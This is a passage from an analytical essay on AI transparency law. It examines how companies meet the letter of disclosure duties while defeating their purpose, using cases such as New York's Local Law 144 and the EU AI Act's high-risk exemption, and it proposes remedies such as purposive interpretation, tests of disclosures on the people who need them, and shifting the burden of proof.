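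But a company can find a fault without knowing where it began. The vendor could keep a set of test CVs with known contents and run them through the software after every model update. It would quickly see that jobs were disappearing from the CVs, even if it knew nothing about the developer's training methods. In their own checklist, Punzi and colleagues ask vendors to identify errors that third-party systems could cause, and suggest evidence such as version control, fallback systems and monitoring for unusual output.

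Testing can't give the vendor everything it needs from the developer. It doesn't show how the developer selected its training data, and some technical checks require access to the model's internal workings, which a vendor using a closed model doesn't have. The vendor also can't predict from testing what the next update will break, so it should negotiate for advance notice of updates and the right to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

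The employer could also let applicants check the work history the software has extracted before it ranks them. None of the five frameworks explicitly requires this, but it would have let the applicant see her extracted history and restore the six years missing from it, without anyone revealing a trade secret.

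## Meeting the wording of a rule while missing its purpose

A company can fully comply with a duty and still leave people no better off. In the Belgian hiring case, the employer could tell the rejected accountant that "other candidates had stronger profiles" and argue that it had explained its decision. Legal scholars have studied this kind of behaviour for decades, mostly in tax and accounting.

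### Creative compliance

Creative compliance means following the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it, as Doreen McBarnet explains in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001). Companies look for gaps in a law, exemptions they can fit into, and precise definitions they can avoid meeting. Unlike ordinary law-breakers, they have a legal argument ready, and even if it fails in court, they usually avoid the penalties and disgrace of fraud.

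For example, British employers once avoided national insurance, a payroll charge, by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to bonuses paid in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Some employers then switched to fine wine, which staff could easily sell but which was not traded on one.

Companies also hid debts in "orphan subsidiaries". A parent company had to include a subsidiary's debts in its accounts if it owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. So the parent and its bank each took half the shares and appointed half the directors. The parent's directors had two votes each, so the parent could win every vote, but the subsidiary met neither test and its debts stayed out of the parent's accounts. In 1989 Parliament replaced the tests with a broader one based on who actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up 50-50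 joint ventures and arguing that neither side controlled them.

### Precise rules and vague ones

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the criminologist John Braithwaite developed a theory of when rules work best and when principles do. *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a study on the UK government's website, summarises the argument. Precise rules suit simple, common situations, such as speeding. In complex, high-stakes areas, a dense set of rules becomes "sign posts" that show a well-advised company how to get around them. Broad principles are harder to evade, but somebody has to interpret them, and an industry may do so first, in a way that suits it.

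Some AI rules set precise limits that companies can stay just under, while others leave key terms for companies to interpret. A company that modifies a general-purpose model could avoid becoming its provider by stopping training at 33% of the computing power used to train the original, just below the European Commission's one-third threshold. ISO/IEC 12792 calls for "appropriate" information and lets the company decide what that is.

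"Sufficiently" and "meaningful" are as vague as "appropriate", but they are less dangerous where an authority or court can overrule the company's interpretation. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, a vendor first judges whether its own system is "sufficiently transparent", and an authority can reject that judgement. The GDPR's "meaningful information" was equally vague until the CJEU clarified some of its meaning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A court may never rule on what "appropriate" means in a voluntary standard.

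Principles can also turn back into rules. McBarnet describes a British accounting standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions, not just the legal form. It took nine years and four drafts because critics objected that the principle was too vague and impractical. Demands for guidance also led to detailed examples, which some people then treated as new rules to work around. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 could have the same effect. They reject "assistant" as a way to tell people they are dealing with AI, so a company that wants to stay ambiguous could look for a word the guidelines don't mention.

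Inspectors can apply vaguely worded standards consistently. In 1987, Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, covering matters such as dignity and a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, report that they had expected inspectors to disagree widely. They sent an independent rater to 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspectors and compared their grades before they conferred. On the homelike environment, the rater and the inspectors chose the same one of three grades in 88% of homes. For total scores, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They found the Australian ratings considerably more consistent than American ones based on far more detailed requirements.

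But government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the Australian standards, and inspectors within each state had the same training. The researchers suspected that inspectors from different states would agree less. AI auditors don't yet have much shared practice of this kind, so they are unlikely to judge "sufficiently transparent" as consistently any time soon.

### New York City's Local Law 144

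New York City's law on hiring software is the best-studied example of an AI transparency duty that produced little transparency. The city began enforcing the law, Local Law 144, on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive. Mayuga (2025), commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, told a council committee that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

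The law defines such a tool as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must use this output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, an employer does so if it:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
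- uses the output to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement.

This precise wording works much like the old test for subsidiaries. If an employer interviews every candidate and counts the interview and the software's score equally, the score doesn't have more weight than any other criterion. The employer can then argue that the law doesn't apply, even if the score decides most of the close cases.

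Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and nobody checks the decision in advance. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this as "unfettered discretion". An employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to record its reasons or tell anyone.

For the bias audit, an independent auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination claim. The law doesn't require the calculation to cover age or disability.

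The results can also mislead without anyone breaking the rules. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, provided that it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose two employers each assess 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Employer B | 50 | 60 | 1.0 |
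| Both together | 100 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 0.85 |

Employer A can publish the pooled ratio of 0.85, even though its own use of the tool selects women half as often as men. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also identify problems with the law's metrics, the reliability of its data and the groups it covers. They developed software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest, but they also saw the difficulties firsthand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

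### What researchers and the state auditor found

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%).

The compliance rate is unknown because the researchers couldn't tell which employers used a covered tool. If all 391 did, fewer than 5% had published the required audit. If a quarter did, the figure was about 18%, and if only the 18 that published audits did, it was 100%. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer publishes nothing and an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Employers may have chosen fair tools, or those with poor results may have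 decided that the law didn't cover them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, gives the main figures. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, the city directed only three to the right place.

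The number of complaints is low partly because complaints depend on the disclosures that some employers fail to make. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish audits, and applicants were often unaware that AI had screened them. Enforcement that relies on complaints therefore works worst against the employers that disclose least. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

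The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Law firms have since warned employers to expect stricter enforcement, but these warnings are weak evidence that inspections have improved.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and ban discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The duty to give notice applies regardless of how much weight the employer gives the output, so employers can't avoid it by giving the output less weight, which is the easiest way to avoid the New York law.

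### When a provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk

The EU AI Act gives providers a similar choice. Hiring software is normally high-risk because Annex III lists it. But under Article 6(3), a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. This exemption is for systems that do at least one of the following:

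- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job. A vendor therefore couldn't use Article 6(3) to exempt software that scores CVs.

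A program that only extracts information from CVs is a harder case. Recital 53 of the Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. If one company sold the extraction program and another sold the ranking program, the first could argue that its product wasn't high-risk. But the Belgian applicant lost her chance because of an extraction error, which gave her three years' experience instead of nine. An authority could argue that leaving out six years of experience materially influences the decision. The provider of the ranking program would still be responsible for its own product.

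A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons before it sells the system and show them to an authority on request. It must also register the system in the EU's database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in the Digital Omnibus, but Parliament and the Council kept it. These duties will matter in practice only from December 2027.

While the EU was negotiating the Act in 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations called the exemption a loophole and asked legislators to remove it. They objected that the company with the most to gain from a low classification would decide whether the main duties applied. Supporters reply that without an exemption, a program that sorts applications by language would face the same requirements as one that ranks the applicants. A national authority can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the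 rules. Those who share Raposo's view that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems have a further reason to support exempting minor ones.

The exemption seems justified, and the written assessment and registration make it much safer than New York's. If a researcher repeated the 391-employer study in Europe, they could at least look for exempt products in the database. But a vendor that decides its product is a "productivity tool" outside Annex III doesn't have to register or explain anything.

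### Disputes over what a duty requires

Companies and their critics have also disagreed about what a disclosure duty or promise means once it applies:

| Dispute | Company's reading | Critics' reading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria's credit score, under the GDPR | A general account of the data and its weighting was enough | The customer needed enough information to check the score | In 2025, the CJEU required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" |
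| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, under voluntary commitments made in Seoul in 2024 | An "experimental" release didn't yet need a model card | Google owed the public safety information once people could use the model | Google published a model card about three weeks after release; nobody had the power to rule |
| xAI's training data, under California's AB 2013 | The law would force it to reveal trade secrets | California replied that a high-level summary needn't do so | In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued |
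| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, under California's SB 53 | Its safety framework required extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy | The framework required them for any model with high cyber capability | OpenAI kept the model on sale and said it would clarify the wording |

In the Google case, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter in August 2025 accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments. The dispute was largely about the word "experimental", a label Google had chosen. If a company can postpone a duty by calling a publicly available product experimental, the duty should depend on public access instead.

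The OpenAI dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework and therefore SB 53, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, though it had written that wording itself. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, ambiguous wording would count against the company that wrote it. No court has yet decided which reading of OpenAI's framework is right.

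These disputes attracted attention because outsiders could see what the companies had published. The disputes can't show how often companies and critics disagree, or how many companies interpret a duty narrowly without anyone noticing.

### Testing the possible causes

It is tempting to blame paper compliance on the differences between frameworks. A company can certainly benefit from them, for example by calling itself transparent in NIST's sense to customers who expect an explanation. But vague wording within one framework, weak enforcement, cost and ignorance could all produce the same empty web page. Each should leave different evidence:

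| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | What the cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between frameworks | Companies under one framework comply better than similar companies under several | New York's problems arose under a single law |
| Vague wording | Compliance improves when the regulator clarifies the wording, with no change in enforcement | Disputes over "meaningful" and over OpenAI's framework; but large developers also left a precisely worded field incomplete |
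| Weak enforcement | Compliance improves when inspections or fines begin, with no change in wording | New York's auditors found far more problems than the city; EU training summaries multiplied as fines approached |
| Cost | Compliance improves when audits become cheaper, or is worse among small companies | Little direct evidence |
| Ignorance | Compliance improves when a regulator simply tells companies about the duty | The ICO found UK employers that misunderstood their own tools |

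Training data summaries are especially useful here because every developer has the same template. The number of summaries rose sharply around the time the Commission gained the power to impose fines. New models or better searching may explain some of the increase, but the timing suggests that enforcement mattered.

Fines didn't improve the contents as much. The template's field for crawled domains is clear, yet the largest developers left the names out. A plausible reason is that the names could help rivals or people with copyright claims, and that developers doubted the Commission would fine them for the omission. Ignorance is an unlikely reason, since these companies have large legal teams and OpenAI filled in the field with categories. The effort involved is also an unlikely reason, since a list of domains is easy to export from a crawler's records.

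New York's evidence also points mainly to enforcement, but less clearly than it first appears. The department and the Comptroller's auditors might have found different numbers of problems because the department was careless, or because they interpreted the law differently. Because employers can classify their own tools, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The city could run an experiment to help find the cause. It would randomly divide employers into five groups, four of which would get different letters and one of which would get none. The first letter would only announce that the law exists, the second would add a clear test of which tools it covers, the third would announce an inspection, and the fourth would offer a free audit. If the inspection letter worked much better than the others, weak enforcement would be the most likely cause. If 5% of employers normally published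 an audit, the city would need about 430 employers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. It would also have to find out which employers used covered tools.

The experiment wouldn't test whether differences between frameworks matter. Researchers could test that by comparing what the same vendors tell customers in New York, Illinois and the EU. The differences matter if vendors disclose most where the law demands most, but they probably matter less than enforcement if vendors give every customer the same sparse information. So far, weak enforcement is the best-supported explanation and differences between frameworks the least, although hardly anyone has tested the latter directly.

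### The case for flexible wording

Legislators often use flexible wording on purpose. A law that listed the exact contents of an explanation in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, might have suited simple scoring models but been useless for language models that write their own reasons. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) argues that broad principles can help rules last in a rapidly changing market and let companies find better ways to comply. Uncertainty can also make companies more cautious, because they don't know the minimum a regulator will accept.

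Black also argues that principles need high trust between regulators and companies, predictable enforcement, and companies willing to do more than the minimum. Bratton (2004), writing about American accounting, doubts that these conditions can be taken for granted. Where companies have captured their regulators, they can interpret principles to suit themselves, and rules restrain them better.

Outside AI, both strict and flexible rules have been linked to failures. *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* cites an inquiry which found that regulation before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had created "rule-following automatons". It also links New Zealand's flexible building rules to about 42,000 leaky homes, at an estimated cost of $11.3 billion.

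The argument for flexibility is convincing for technical methods, which change quickly, but much weaker for rules on who should receive information and when. Whether the software uses a list of rules or a language model, a rejected applicant will need to know what it extracted from her CV. A law can therefore leave the method of explanation open while specifying the recipient, the deadline and the minimum contents. Local Law 144 did almost the reverse by prescribing the calculation and letting employers decide whether anyone would see it.

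### Reading a rule by its purpose

One remedy is purposive interpretation, in which a court or regulator interprets a duty in light of its purpose. The CJEU did this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A list of data types might have met the wording of "meaningful information", but it didn't help the customer contest the decision. The remedy can be slow, however. The ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first found the company's explanation inadequate.

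Regulators may also hesitate to use such a power. The UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel could reject accounts that followed every rule but didn't give a "true and fair view". McBarnet found that by 2001, ten years after the panel was created, it had never used this power against creative compliance. A regulator that brings a case risks encouraging other companies to copy the defendant if it loses, and looking arbitrary if it wins. The concern about arbitrariness has some force, because a company should be able to find out what a law requires before it pays a fine of €15 million.

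Combining detailed rules with stated principles would reduce this problem. Duff, in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, credits Braithwaite with the idea and thinks it would make broad anti-avoidance rules easier to apply consistently. *Constructing Compliance* favours the same approach for entire tax codes. Guidelines on Article 86 of the AI Act, for example, could require employers to list the main facts the software used and how each affected the result, and could add the principle that the explanation must let the applicant discover a mistake. An employer that included the wrong job history somewhere in 40 pages of data, where the applicant was unlikely to find it, would satisfy the rule but not the principle.

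### Testing disclosures on the people who need them

A regulator could also test whether a disclosure works. For an explanation of CV scores, it could plant an error in each of several fictional applications, give volunteers the CVs and the explanations, and count how many of them find the errors. This resembles the Australian inspections, which focused on residents' lives rather than the home's paperwork. Such tests would also give "sufficiently" and "meaningful" a measure, which they now lack.

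The sample would have to be reasonably large. If 16 of 20 volunteers found the error, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. If 160 of 200 found it, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%. Legislators would still have to choose a pass mark, and companies would have a reason to write explanations to suit the test. An independent tester should therefore choose the volunteers and the errors, and change the errors each time.

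Such tests would be too expensive for every small vendor to run on every update. They make most sense for widely used products and standard templates, such as a rejection letter that thousands of employers could use. They also can't show whether an explanation accurately describes what the software does, since volunteers might easily understand a false one. An auditor would have to check that separately.

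### Making the company prove its case

Null compliance exists because outsiders must prove that a law applies before they can ask why a company ignored it. Legislators could reverse the burden of proof. New York City, for example, could presume that any software that scores or ranks candidates is covered unless the employer has filed a short statement explaining why it isn't. An employer with neither an audit nor a statement would then be breaking the law, so outsiders could treat an empty web page as evidence of a violation.

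Australian tax law has a precedent for shifting the burden of proof. The tax commissioner can determine that a taxpayer has committed fraud or evasion, and the taxpayer must then prove otherwise. *The Burden of Proof in Taxation Disputes* argues that this offends procedural fairness and legal certainty. The objection is weaker when a company only has to explain how its own software works, because the company has the evidence and the applicant doesn't. If a small employer has to prove something that only its vendor knows, the objection is stronger. The employer should be able to meet its burden with a statement from the vendor, and the vendor should be liable if that statement is false.

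The type of proof matters too. American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. If a company could meet its burden of proof by showing a policy and a training certificate, the reform would mostly produce more policies and certificates. An employer that claims its software only assists recruiters should instead have to produce a sample of past decisions that shows how often recruiters departed from the software's score.
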